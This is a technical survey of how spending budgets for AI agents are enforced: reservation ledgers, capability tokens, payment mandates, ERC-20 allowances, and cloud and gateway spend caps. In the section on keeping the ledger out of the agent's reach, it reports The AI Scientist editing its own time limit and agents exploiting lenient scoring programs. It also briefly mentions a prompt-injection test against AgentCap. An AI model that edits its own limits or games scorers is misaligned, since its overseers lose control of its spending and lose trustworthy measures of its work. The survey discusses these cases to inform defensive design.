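Zhang distinguishes a preflight check from a durable reservation. A preflight check rejects actions early if they cannot fit in the budget, but it holds nothing, so two agents can both pass it and together exceed the budget. A durable reservation records an action's maximum use in a database before the action starts, so it survives a crash. The system saves the reservation and a record of the intended action in the same transaction, and applies every charge to the agent's process and all the processes above it.

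After a crash, the system looks at what it recorded:

| What the record shows | What happens to the budget |
|---|---|
| No record of the action | Nothing, because the system never sent the request |
| A record, and proof that the request never went out | The system releases the reservation |
| A record, and the request may have gone out | The system charges the maximum, unless it has a better measurement |

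In the last case, the system marks the outcome as unknown and does not automatically resend the request. Zhang states that a missing response, a timeout or a crashed process is never evidence that nothing happened.

Charging the maximum can waste budget. If a payment of 80 never went out, the agent loses the use of 80. But if the ledger released the 80 and the payment had gone through, the agent could spend the same 80 again, as in the original race.

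The same reasoning applies to reservations that expire. Without an expiry time, an agent that crashes could hold part of the budget indefinitely. If a purchase is still awaiting approval, the ledger can safely release its reservation after a day, because no payment has been sent. If the software has already sent the payment, then when the reservation expires it should ask the supplier what happened and, if it gets no answer, count the maximum as spent. The software must also reject expired reservations, because a slow agent might try to use one after another agent has reserved the same money.

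### Retries and refunds

An agent that gets no reply will often try again. Suppose it paid 80 and the reply was lost. If the retry carries the same idempotency key (an identifier for the request) as the original, a supplier that supports such keys returns the first result without taking a second payment. The ledger must also use the key to recognise the retry, or it will count 160 against the budget when the agent has spent only 80.

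The opposite error is more dangerous. If the ledger treats the retry as a duplicate but the supplier does not, the supplier charges 160 while the ledger records only 80. Most retries in Srivastava and Paul's simulation lacked a key, so the ledger should leave a retry out of the total only if the supplier won't charge for it again.

Each attempt at a model call, including retries, may be billed, but Zhang's system groups the attempts as one logical call and makes a single reservation for it. Zhang points out that the system's counters therefore don't measure how many requests were sent or how much money was spent. A quota of 20 calls could cover more than 20 requests.

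Agents can also overspend by repeating calls in a loop. Khan collected 110 public reports of overspending or missing budget controls from 21 software projects, and retry loops were the largest group, with 27. The collection can't show how common such failures are, because Khan searched for them, and two raters agreed only moderately on how to group the reports. In these loops, each retry is a separate call with its own cost, so the ledger should charge for each one.

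Agent libOS can restore an agent to an earlier saved state, but this does not reverse payments or messages that have already gone out. A ledger should therefore not be part of the state that an agent can restore. Otherwise, returning the agent to its state at nine in the morning would also return the budget it had at nine, even though it had paid suppliers since then.

When a supplier refunds a purchase, the ledger can subtract the amount from *S* only once the money has arrived. Similarly, in O'Neil's example, a planned return raises the highest possible stock at once, but raises the lowest only when the return is complete.

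Refunds also let an agent spend the same money repeatedly. With a budget of 100, it can buy something for 100, return it and buy again without its net spending ever exceeding 100. A principal who worries about the number of transactions, perhaps because each one carries a risk of fraud, needs a second total that refunds do not reduce.

### Ledgers on several machines

On one machine, a lock is enough to make the reservation atomic. When agents run on several machines, they must coordinate to enforce a hard cap. The most direct way is to share a single ledger. Every reservation then has to cross the network, and if agents cannot reach the ledger, they must either stop or spend without a check. Khan's library works only within one program, and Khan recommends a shared quota service for budgets that span several machines.

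An alternative is to divide the budget in advance. If three machines each receive 300 from a budget of 900, they cannot overspend it, even without contacting each other. But a machine with 100 left has to refuse a purchase of 200, even if the other two have 600 unspent between them. It can ask for a larger share, so the machines still have to coordinate, but less often.

O'Neil defends this approach with the example of a company that does business on several continents over unreliable communication lines. The company puts the money for a deal into a separate account, so if a line fails, only that money is stuck. The final confirmation can also wait, because the money is already set aside.

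A looser design gives every machine a copy of the balance and exchanges updates every few seconds. With 900 left, three machines could each spend 900 before the next update, for a total of 2,700. Limiting how fast each machine can spend reduces this risk. With a limit of 10 a second per machine and updates every five seconds, the three machines can exceed the cap by at most 150. This may be acceptable for model calls that cost a fraction of a cent, but not for large payments.

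### Keeping the ledger out of the agent's reach

None of this works if the agent can change the numbers. It could erase its charges from the ledger, reduce them by editing the price list, or raise the cap in the settings. The agent should therefore not be able to edit any of the three. The system should also take the true cost from the provider's receipt rather than from the agent's account of what it did.

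An agent that knows the company's card number can pay without going through the ledger, so the software that keeps the ledger should also hold the card details and make the payments. Zhang gives a similar caveat about Agent libOS, which controls only the actions that pass through it.

An error in the ledger's rules can let an agent raise its own budget, just as write access would. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts when one agent gave part of its budget to another, so an agent that handed over −100 would have gained 100. The next version rejected negative amounts. *Concordat* also has no data on model prices, so a dollar cap can count only the costs that the application reports.

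*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a well-known case of an agent changing its own limit. The system runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. When experiments ran past their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Sakana AI, the company behind the system, described it as "modifying and launching its own execution script".

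The released code suggests a more ordinary explanation than an escape. The limit appears to have been in the experiment script, which the system was supposed to edit, and nothing in the released instructions told it to leave the limit alone. The case is good evidence that a limit is ineffective if it is in a file the agent can edit, whatever the agent's reasons for editing it. It does little to show that the system wanted more resources.

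The released version keeps the time limit in the separate program that runs the experiments. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the same system, reports that the system still has little isolation from the computer it runs on, and recommends limits on storage and running processes. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes agents that carry out studies with human participants. The coding agent in that system can set its own time limit, up to a fixed ceiling.

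*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) separates the two more strictly, because the system it describes is allowed to rewrite its own prompts and tools. The budget, the rules and the programs that score the system's work are kept in a part that the system cannot write to. This part checks a spending cap ($4 per run by default) before every model call, keeps its own record of tool calls, and rejects any proposed edit that would change its files.

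However, an agent with a write-protected ledger can still look for actions that the ledger's rules undercount. Ganesan reports that agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within one round of work.

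## Tokens and payment mandates that carry a budget

A principal's own software can check the ledger before every action, but a supplier's server or a sub-agent at another company usually can't. So an agent that deals with them has to bring proof of what it is allowed to do, and many designs write the budget into that proof.

The proof is usually a capability token, a transferable credential that gives whoever holds it a stated, limited authority. For example, a token might allow its holder to call one search service and spend up to 100 before five o'clock. The issuer signs the token cryptographically, so the service can detect any change to it without contacting the issuer. A holder that passes work to another agent can give that agent a token with no more authority than the original. Security engineers call this attenuation.

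### From processor time to signed tokens

Operating systems handed out budgets through capabilities long before AI agents existed. In KeyKOS, an operating system from the 1980s, a program could use only the things for which it held a capability, including storage and processor time. It drew storage from an object called a space bank and processor time from one called a meter, and either could have a limit. The operating system kept the counts, so a program's remaining allowance fell as it used storage or processor time.

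Counting uses is harder when credentials travel between computers with different owners. In 2007, Kevin Bowers and colleagues described consumable credentials, which can be used only a limited number of times, for example to open a door once. A designated server has to confirm that a credential still has uses left before anyone can rely on it.

Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, brought attenuation to web services. The holder of a macaroon can add a condition, such as an earlier expiry time, without contacting the issuer, and later holders can't remove it. But a service needs the issuer's secret key to check a macaroon, so any service that can check one can also forge one, as Prakash points out in *AIP* (2026). AIP, a proposed identity protocol for agents, builds on a newer format called Biscuit. Services check Biscuit tokens with a public key, which can't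 be used to forge them.

### Why a signed token cannot hold a balance

If an agent has a token for 100 and spends 80, the remaining balance is 20, but the token is still signed for 100. The issuer could sign a new token for 20, but the agent can keep a copy of the old one, and the signature on the copy is still valid. A supplier that sees only the token can't tell whether the agent has used it before.

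Some tokens work only for an agent that can prove it holds a particular private key. This stops a thief from using a stolen copy, but the agent itself can still use the token twice. A short expiry time limits how long the agent can reuse it, but software can make many payments in a minute. Even a single-use token requires someone to record that the agent has used it.

A signed token can therefore state a ceiling, but a falling balance needs a record outside the token that someone keeps up to date.

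AIP uses the budget only as a ceiling. The user's system signs the token's first block, which states the tools the agent may use, a budget, an expiry time and how many times agents may pass the token on. Each agent that delegates work adds its own signed block, which can narrow these limits but not widen them. In Prakash's example, the user's system grants 500 cents to an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, and the orchestrator grants 100 of them to a research agent. The service that receives the token checks that 100 is no more than 500, but not how much the research agent has already spent.

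Prakash acknowledges this and leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents. One of AIP's standard checks requires the budget to be at most 50, but it reads the budget from the token, so it gives the same result for the first purchase and the hundredth. When an agent finishes its work, it can add an optional block that reports the actual cost. Unless someone else verifies the block, an auditor must rely on the agent's own report.

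In Prakash's tests, AIP rejected all 600 attacks, which included altered tokens, expired tokens and attempts to use a tool that the token did not cover. In a separate set of 100 tests, it also rejected every attempt to widen a token's authority, including by raising its budget. None of these tests involved spending the same budget twice, and Prakash lists reuse of a token before it expires among the attacks that AIP can't prevent by itself. The tests are good evidence that an agent can't raise the budget in its token, but they don't show that AIP keeps the agent's total spending within that budget.

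A service can check a token without contacting anyone, but it can't see how much of the budget remains. Checking this way saves little time in practice. In a test with live calls to a language model, AIP's work took 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds, so a 20-millisecond ledger lookup would also have gone unnoticed. It is more useful between companies that share no ledger, where a ceiling may be all that a service can check.

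*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) keeps the remaining budget outside the token. The signed token states how many calls the agent starts with, and a gateway between the agent and its tools checks how many remain before forwarding each call. Copying the token gives the agent no extra calls as long as the gateway counts every copy under the same identifier and the agent has no other route to the tools.

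AgentCap's budget is a quota, so it limits the number of calls but not their size. In a sample banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, but the rule sets no maximum amount. Each quota applies to a single token, and the system issues a new token for each request it approves, so an agent can request ten tokens to make ten payments. Each request has to pass checks on its purpose and recipient, but the sample rule doesn't cap the number of requests. A limit for the whole session would need another counter.

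A budget also allows any call, legitimate or malicious, until it runs out. In one test, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao exposed an agent to malicious instructions. A simplified version of AgentCap that checked only expiry and budget let eight calls through before the budget ran out. The full system also checked whether each call fitted the task, so it completed the legitimate work and blocked all three malicious calls.

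### Why attenuation is not conservation

Suppose a parent agent has a token for 100 and gives five sub-agents tokens for 100 each. None of the new tokens exceeds the parent's, so every transfer satisfies attenuation. But if services check only the tokens, the five sub-agents can spend 500 between them, and the parent can still spend its own 100.

The excess grows with each level of delegation. If each of the five sub-agents gives tokens to five more, and each of those does the same, the third level has 125 tokens worth 12,500 in total. AIP's default depth limit of three delegations would not prevent this.

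Conservation means that the budgets handed to sub-agents, added together, never exceed what the giver had left. If the parent has a budget *B* and has spent or reserved *S*, the two rules for sub-agents' budgets *b*₁ to *b*ₙ are:

- Attenuation: *b*ᵢ ≤ *B* for every sub-agent
- Conservation: *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B* − *S*, with no *b*ᵢ below zero

A service can check attenuation by reading one chain of tokens. To check conservation, it must also know what the parent has given its other sub-agents, which a sub-agent's token doesn't record. AgentCap's delegation rule compares each sub-agent's budget with its parent's but doesn't limit the total across sub-agents. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report that AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or use it in an unrelated session. Those checks would not have caught five sub-agents that each stayed within their own tokens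 but together overspent the parent's budget.

The parent can keep total spending within the budget by dividing it, giving each of the five sub-agents 20 and keeping nothing for itself. As with a budget divided among machines, a sub-agent that runs out cannot use money left in another's share.

Alternatively, all five can draw on the same ledger entry. Each token can then carry a limit of 100, because the ledger blocks any payment that would take their combined spending past 100. Zhang's Agent libOS does this by applying each charge to an agent's process and to every process above it. But one sub-agent can use up the whole budget before the others start.

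A shared ledger can be combined with a spending ceiling in each token. If five sub-agents share a budget of 100 and each token has a ceiling of 40, the ceilings add up to 200, but the ledger still stops the group at 100. The ledger protects the principal by capping total spending, and attenuation limits how much of the shared budget one sub-agent can take from the others.

### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

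In *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), a contract limits an agent's use of several quantities at once, such as tokens, calls, web searches and dollars, and ends when the agent reaches any of the limits. An orchestrator can write contracts for other agents, but an explicit conservation rule prevents their combined shares of each quantity from exceeding the orchestrator's own limit.

The orchestrator can divide the budget equally, in proportion to the expected work, or according to what the agents request. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10% to 15% for surprises. When an agent finishes, the unused part of its share returns to the reserve. Suppose an orchestrator with 100 keeps 10 and gives three agents 30 each. If one finishes after spending 12, its remaining 18 returns to the reserve, which then holds 28. This reduces the waste from dividing the budget in advance, but an agent that needs more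 has to wait for another to finish.

The researchers tested the rule on a chain of three agents that researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report, with a combined limit of 100,000 tokens. In all 50 runs, the agents' shares added up to no more than this limit. The software checks the sum when it creates the shares, so the result confirms that the check works but provides little evidence of how much the agents spend.

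Token spending is harder to control. In one run, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. The system can count a model call's tokens only after the call finishes, so a long call can take an agent well past its share. The overrun of 16,000 tokens exceeds the suggested reserve of 15% of 100,000, so the reserve would not have covered it if the other two agents had used their full shares. Reserving the maximum number of tokens each call could use before it starts would prevent most overruns of this kind.

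A separate experiment by Ye and Tan measured how limits affect an agent's work. One agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, the pair used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem. With no token budget and up to six rounds, they used 34,606. The lower average is so far below 50,000 that the token budget probably stopped few runs, if any. It is more likely that the agents used fewer tokens because of the limit on rounds and the prompts that told them how much they had left. Under the tighter limits, the success rate was 52.9% rather than 60.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

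*Concordat* conserves the budget through a single operation called a split. When an agent hands work to another, the software subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget. An agent with 100 that gives away 30 keeps 70, so the two can't both spend the 30. The second agent also can't have unlimited use of anything that is limited for the first. Otherwise, an agent with ten tool calls left could create a sub-agent with no limit on tool calls.

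The early version of *Concordat* that accepted negative amounts shows why conservation needs the condition that no share is below zero. The sub-agent's debt equaled the first agent's gain, so a check on the sum of the two budgets would have passed, but the first agent could still spend its enlarged budget.

### Payment mandates

A purchase involves a shop, a payment company and often a card network, none of which can see the principal's ledger. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives them signed statements of what the user has authorised. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for online authentication.

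AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls these statements mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay for it and goes to the payment companies. Either kind can be open, which sets conditions for a future purchase, or closed, which authorises one purchase at a final price. If the user is away when the agent finds a suitable item, the agent signs the closed mandate itself and presents it alongside the open one that the user signed earlier.

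An open payment mandate can include these constraints, among others:

| Constraint | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Amount range | The size of a single payment |
| Budget | The total of all payments under the mandate |
| Recurrence | How often the agent may pay and, optionally, how many times |
| Allowed payees | Which merchants the agent may pay |
| Allowed payment instruments | Which cards or accounts the agent may use |
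| Execution date | The earliest and latest date of payment |

The amount range works like a per-action limit, since it doesn't restrict the number of payments. The budget limits the running total. Suppose a mandate allows monthly payments of up to $100, at most twelve times, with a budget of $1,000. If the agent pays $100 a month, the budget blocks the eleventh payment, even though the recurrence constraint allows twelve.

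#### Who keeps the total

Checking the budget means adding the new payment to all earlier payments under the mandate, and AP2 requires the total to include each payment once it has gone through. The definition of the budget constraint doesn't specify who keeps this total, but the verification rules suggest that the credential provider, which supplies the card or account details for a purchase, does. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the credential provider to check the payment against every constraint in the open payment mandate, and requires the same of a card network if one is involved. A merchant could not keep the total because it sees only its own sales.

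A credential provider can enforce the budget across any number of merchants if every payment goes through it. But an open mandate can allow several payment instruments. The documentation gives an example with a card and an account on UPI, India's instant payment system. If different providers handle the two, each can total only the payments it processes. Unless the providers share a total, the agent could spend $1,000 through each under a single $1,000 budget.

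The documentation is also inconsistent about units. Payment amounts are in cents, so 19,900 means $199, but the sample budget is 1000.00, which looks like dollars. A provider that compared the two numbers directly would refuse a $199 payment under a $1,000 budget. The opposite mistake, reading a budget of 100,000 cents as $100,000, would make it a hundred times too large.

#### Using a mandate twice

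An open mandate contains the agent's public key, so a thief can't use a copy without the matching private key. AP2 also recommends the shortest expiry time that leaves the agent enough time for the task. Neither measure stops the agent from using the same open mandate for two purchases. AP2's *Flow Examples* address this by forbidding the agent from creating overlapping mandates until it receives a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed.

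This is an odd place for the rule, because AP2 treats an agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker. AP2 requires ordinary code, rather than a language model, to handle validation and processing, which helps if the model makes a mistake but not if an attacker controls the agent's software. The credential provider's record is a stronger control because the agent can't change it.

The rule also conflicts, if followed literally, with the recurrence constraint, which exists to allow repeated use of a mandate. After a successful purchase the agent has no failure receipt, so it could never use the mandate again. Recurring payments are presumably meant to be an exception.

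For a shopping list, AP2 prevents splitting more directly. The merchant checks that the purchase contains everything on the list in the open checkout mandate, so the agent can't spread the list over several purchases. This also rules out legitimate splitting, such as buying shoes from one shop and socks from another. According to the documentation, a later extension could allow such splitting but would have to prevent duplicate orders.

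AP2 does not yet cover an agent that passes a mandate to another agent, so it has no conservation rule for sub-agents.

### When a count works better than an amount

Payments that each have a valid signature may together be something the principal never approved. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a finance agent that has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. Before leaving, the payer signs permission for each payment to go to its original recipient or to one alternative, but allows at most one change of recipient in total. The company later decides which change to make, if any, but the payments fall due before the payment service can verify that decision.

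Suppose the company decides to change the recipient of the 12-unit payment. A compromised agent can ignore the decision and mix permissions from different plans. The payment service could limit the total that goes to alternative recipients, but the limit would have to be at least 12 to allow the change the company wants. It could instead allow only one payment to an alternative recipient. The worst outcomes are:

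| Limit on payments to alternative recipients | Worst set of wrong payments | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 units in total | 12 to the original recipient, 4 to each of three alternatives | 24 |
| One payment | 12 to the original recipient, 4 to one alternative | 16 |

Unlike a quota, a limit on the amount allows the agent to replace one large change with three small ones. No rule could reduce the loss below 16 without blocking a plan that the payer approved. The agent can carry out the approved plan that changes one of the 4-unit payments, and the payment service cannot detect that the company chose a different plan.

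Each signed permission fixes the payment amount, so the agent controls only how many permissions it uses. It therefore can't combine small actions into large ones, which quotas normally encourage. A principal should cap the quantity that the agent is free to change.

The quota's advantage is modest in more realistic data. For batches of 16 to 64 payments based on amounts from IBM's simulated banking data, Zheng and colleagues calculate that the quota reduces the worst-case loss by 16% to 17% compared with the amount limit. Across 760 smaller cases from another dataset, the reduction is 2.7%. If all payments are the same size, the two limits give the same result.

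### Token allowances on Ethereum

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of payments that many computers keep. It also runs programs called smart contracts, which can hold money and enforce rules for spending it. Many digital currencies on Ethereum follow a standard called ERC-20. Ethereum users call the units of these currencies tokens, meaning money rather than credentials.

Under ERC-20, an owner can give another account an allowance. If the allowance is 100 and the other account takes 30, the currency's smart contract reduces the allowance to 70. *SoK*, the survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes allowances as one way to delegate spending to an agent. An allowance is a balance rather than a ceiling, because the blockchain records how much is left and the agent can't gain anything by copying that figure.

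When several agents have allowances on the same account, its balance also limits their combined spending. If an owner with 100 units gives five agents allowances of 100 each, together they can take only 100. If the account holds 1,000, they can take 500. An owner that wants a firm limit can therefore move a fixed amount into a separate account for its agents.

The standard has a well-known flaw when an owner changes an allowance. Suppose the owner reduces it from 100 to 50. Pending transactions on Ethereum are usually visible to others before they take effect, so the spender can see the change coming and take the full 100 first. Once the change sets the allowance to 50, the spender can take that too, for a total of 150.

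The flaw arises because the owner sets a new figure without knowing how much the spender has already taken. The usual remedy is to set the allowance to zero, check how much the spender has taken and only then set the new figure. Without the check, the problem returns. Some smart contracts also let the owner lower an allowance by a given amount. If the allowance is 100 and the spender has already taken all of it, a reduction of 50 fails, so the spender gets at most 100.

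Many applications avoid repeated approvals by asking for an unlimited allowance. This saves the owner time and transaction fees, but it removes the budget, so the application can spend everything in the owner's account, including any money that arrives later.

### Cumulative spending in agent payment systems

*SoK* criticises authorisation rules for ignoring cumulative spending and says an agent can exploit this by repeating, splitting or timing its payments. It classes ERC-20 allowances as rules for single transactions. I think this understates what they do, because each withdrawal reduces the allowance, which limits the total that one spender can take in one currency.

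The criticism applies better to an owner who gives out several allowances. Each currency's smart contract records a separate allowance for each spender, and none adds up the owner's allowances. An owner who wants to risk 500 in total across three currencies and four agents has to calculate suitable allowances or use software that keeps a combined total.

A programmable wallet can keep that total. It is a smart contract that holds the owner's money and checks each payment against its rules before making it. The survey lists cumulative spending limits among the rules these wallets can enforce, which fits poorly with its broader criticism. The technology is available, but the owner has to set the limit and make every agent pay through the same wallet.

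Card payments have a similar gap. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives agents payment credentials with limits set by the user but, according to *SoK*, authorises each interaction independently. The paper recommends that future payment systems consider how much an agent has already spent, how often it pays and whom it pays, and tighten its limits when its behaviour changes.

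## Spending caps in cloud and AI services

An agent that never buys anything still costs its principal money, because the principal pays for every model call and every hour on a rented server. Providers of these services let customers set a monthly budget. For a long time, most of these budgets only triggered a warning when spending reached the limit, but in 2026 several providers added caps that stop the service.

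### How usage becomes a bill

The provider's servers record each use of a metered service, such as a model call that read 2,000 tokens and wrote 500. Other software gathers these records, multiplies each quantity by its price, subtracts discounts and credits, and adds the result to the customer's account. A budget based on billing data doesn't include a charge until these steps are complete.

Spending can take hours to show up in a cloud budget. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns customers that their costs may pass a budget's threshold before it can notify them. AWS says it updates budget figures up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. On Google Cloud, customers' actual costs usually appear within a day but sometimes take longer, according to its *Manage spend cap budgets*. Customers of Snowflake, a data-storage company, can shorten the delay to one hour, but the budget then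 uses more computing time, which costs them more, according to Snowflake's *Sep 25, 2025* (2025).

Until the figures arrive, the agent keeps spending:

overshoot ≈ spending rate × delay

Suppose a fault sends a group of agents into a loop that costs $50 an hour, and the customer has a cap of $1,000. The overshoot depends on how long the service takes to stop after spending reaches the cap:

| Delay | Spending past the cap |
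|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about $4 |
| 1 hour | $50 |
| 12 hours | $600 |
| 24 hours | $1,200 |

The overshoot doesn't depend on the size of the cap. With a 12-hour delay, the same loop would bring the spending of a customer with a $100 cap to $700, seven times the limit.

A customer can allow for this by setting the cap below the most it can afford. According to AWS, the add-on Budget Controls for AWS acts at 90% of the limit to leave such a margin. On a $1,000 limit, the margin is $100, enough for two hours of the loop. The right margin depends on how fast the agents spend when something goes wrong, which is hard to predict.

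A provider could avoid most overshoot by reserving the maximum cost of each request before running it. AWS offers something close to this on Braket, its service for running programs on quantum computers. If a user requests more repetitions of a task than the spending limit allows, Braket stops the task from starting.

Google Cloud instead tracks spending faster by estimating costs for some services from list prices, without waiting for billing data. Caps on AI services take effect within minutes, according to *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026). But the estimate ignores discounts, so a customer with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap would lose the service after about $800 in actual charges.

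### Alerts and hard caps

An alert reports that spending has reached a limit, while a hard cap blocks further requests. Because alerts do not stop spending, many companies wrote their own software to do so, according to Google Cloud. Some of this software removed the payment method from the account, a drastic step that takes time to undo.

On a settings page, a spending limit that blocks requests can look like one that doesn't. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a monthly spend limit on its platform does not stop requests unless the customer also turns on a separate setting, "Enforce a hard limit", which makes requests fail once spending reaches the limit.

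A hard cap can also turn into an alert without the customer changing anything. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that when OpenAI introduced project caps in 2024, it told customers it would reject requests past the limit. In a later thread on OpenAI's forum, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a customer reported spending $1,800 on a project with a $1,000 cap. In another thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer set a $1 limit on a test project, exceeded it, and reported that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the change from cap to alert. According to the software vendor Torii, OpenAI removed its hard caps in 2026 and restored them on 22 July. The forum posts disagree about when the caps stopped working, but anyone who relies on a cap can test it cheaply with a $1 limit.

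### What each provider shuts off

Google Cloud launched its Spend Caps as a public preview on 28 July 2026. AWS announced project spend limits on 16 September, but AWS says only a limited number of customers can use them so far. OpenAI and Anthropic sell model calls rather than servers, so they have less to shut off. Anthropic describes its caps on its *Rate limits* page.

| Provider | What one monthly cap covers | What stops | What can still cost money |
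|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | One service in one project | New requests to that service | Requests in progress, storage, fixed commitments |
| AWS | One project | All the project's resources | Storage, when an optional control stops resources early |
| OpenAI | An organisation or a project | API requests | Requests that arrive before the cap takes effect |
| Anthropic | An organisation or a workspace | API requests | Some usage that a default-workspace limit may not count |

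An API is the interface through which one program uses another, and agents call language models through one.

Google Cloud's spending caps cover only four services, including the Gemini API and Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs. Each cap applies to one service in one project, so a company with ten projects that each use all four services would need forty caps. According to Google Cloud, a triggered cap lifts automatically at the start of the next month, so a faulty agent that it stopped on the 30th could resume spending on the 1st. Nambi writes instead that the cap stays in place until someone lifts it. If someone lifts the cap by hand, it does not trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount.

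AWS's limit covers more and has harsher effects. It stops everything in the project, and if the customer does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. Three optional controls act earlier, based on a forecast of when the project will reach its limit:

- About seven days before, AWS stops new resources from launching.
- About five days before, it pauses idle resources.
- About four days before, it pauses the active resources that cost the most.

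These controls suit spending that rises gradually. An agent that can use up a month's limit in an afternoon gives far less warning.

Pausing an expensive resource can also mean deleting it. To pause a virtual server, AWS copies its disks and then terminates it, and the customer pays a small amount to store the copies. On Bedrock, its service for AI models, AWS deletes reserved capacity along with any custom model the customer trained there, and the customer has to train the model again.

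The two companies also differ on who pays for an overshoot. Google Cloud bills the customer for it as usual. AWS describes its limit as the most that a customer will pay for a project in a month, before tax. To restart a paused project, the customer must set a new limit high enough to cover what they have already spent and any usage that AWS hasn't charged for. This suggests that AWS absorbs the overshoot only while the project stays paused.

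#### Caps on model calls

An OpenAI organisation can set one spending cap for all its projects and another for each project, and a request fails if spending has reached either one. Anthropic caps most customers' monthly spending according to their usage tier, at $500 in the lowest standard tier and $1,000 and $200,000 in the next two. A customer can set a lower limit for its organisation and separate limits for its workspaces. The workspace limits may add up to more than the organisation's limit, which still applies to the total. A shared ledger with a spending ceiling for each sub-agent works the same way.

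A spending limit on the default workspace might not count or stop sessions of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents, or some use of its coding agent, Claude Code. The organisation's limit does cover them, so a company that runs agents in that workspace should set that limit too.

Spending caps at both companies can also cause software to keep retrying requests that will fail. When spending reaches a hard limit at OpenAI or a tier cap at Anthropic, the customer's program receives error 429, the same error it receives for sending requests too quickly. Waiting a few seconds and trying again is the right response to sending requests too quickly, but not to reaching a spending cap, which may last until the next month. The program has to check a more specific code in the error to tell the two apart.

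### Settings on a gateway

Many companies give all their engineers and agents the same key to a provider's service, so the provider's bill can't show which of them spent the money, as the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2026) points out. A gateway can keep separate totals because every request passes through it on the way to the provider. Cloudflare added spend limits to its AI Gateway in June 2026.

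According to Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, each rule sets a dollar amount and a time window. The administrator can then divide the budget by provider, model or a label that the company attaches to its own requests, such as an agent's name. A rule can give each provider, model or label value its own budget, or apply to only one of them.

Suppose three agents use two providers, and the administrator sets a budget of $100 a day:

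| Dimensions of the rule | Separate budgets | Most the agents can spend in a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $100 |
| Split by agent | 3 | $300 |
| Split by agent and provider | 6 | $600 |
| Only agent A | 1 | $100 for A, no limit for the others |

The same $100 budget can therefore carry very different amounts of risk. An administrator can limit both each agent's spending and the total by combining two rules, for example $100 for each agent and $250 for all of them together. This works because the gateway checks every rule that applies and blocks the request if any budget has run out.

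Split budgets also depend on accurate labels. The gateway accepts whatever label the application sends, so an agent that can write its own label could get another $100 budget by changing it. Cloudflare addresses this by taking the identity from its login service instead. In June, it was testing, with selected customers, a version that also gives each agent a verified name.

A budget can use a fixed window, which resets at midnight, on Monday or on the first of the month, or a rolling window, which always covers the most recent day, week or month. When spending reaches the limit, the gateway either blocks requests or sends them to a cheaper model. Switching models keeps work going, but the cheaper model needs its own limit because it also costs money. The gateway records the cost of each request only after it finishes, so a burst of simultaneous requests can push spending past the limit.

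Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a similar gateway that companies run themselves. It caps each developer's spending by day, week or month. A limit set for a group or a whole organisation applies to each member separately, though an administrator could easily misread it as a shared total. An organisation with 200 developers and a limit of $500 a month could spend $100,000 a month.

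If Anthropic's gateway doesn't recognise a model, it charges a standard price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so no model is free. Cloudflare's limits, by contrast, apply only to models with known prices. If Anthropic's gateway can't reach the database that holds its spending totals, it lets requests through by default, so the cap doesn't apply during the outage. An administrator can choose to block requests instead, but a database failure would then stop every developer's work.

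### A catalogue of overspending

Most evidence of how agents overspend comes from complaints. Of the 110 public reports that Khan collected, 63 are confirmed incidents in which a user described an overrun. In another 28, developers acknowledged that their software lacked a working budget control. The rest are 14 requests for such a control and 5 borderline cases.

Khan looked for agent software on GitHub with at least 1,000 stars from users. Each project also had to offer a budget or token limit, or have a public issue reporting overspending. Khan then searched the issues for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop" and kept reports that described a loss or a specific fault, or in which a developer acknowledged the problem. A second person labelled the reports independently, and the two agreed well on the type of each report. The counts by cause below are less certain, and they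 cover all 110 reports, not just the 63 incidents.

| Main cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats calls in a loop | 27 |
| Costs are hard to see or measure | 22 |
| The text sent with each call keeps growing | 13 |
| Storage multiplies the cost | 13 |
| The budget control is missing or broken | 12 |
| Work spreads across sub-agents | 11 |
| The software silently drops settings meant for the provider | 6 |
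| Images or other media inflate the input | 6 |

A spending cap would limit the damage from all of these faults, but it would not fix them. In one case, a single image sent as text exceeded the model's input limit 31 times over. In another, a component that summarised an agent's work used up to two million tokens in one call. A cap checked after each call could not have prevented that charge.

The known losses are modest. The largest, reported by a single user, is about $2,150 and makes up most of the catalogue's total. A Claude Code user reported spending $235 in four days. A company that lost far more might well have complained to its provider privately, so the catalogue is poor evidence of how large losses can get.

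Developers often fixed the faults within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which they stopped an overrun before a user paid for it. Khan's method would probably miss such cases, because users rarely report charges that were prevented.

The sample also covers only projects in English with public code, so it leaves out closed products such as the code editor Cursor. Khan dates the collection of the 109 reports to the summer and autumn of 2025, but 15 of them are from 2026, so that account can't be entirely right.

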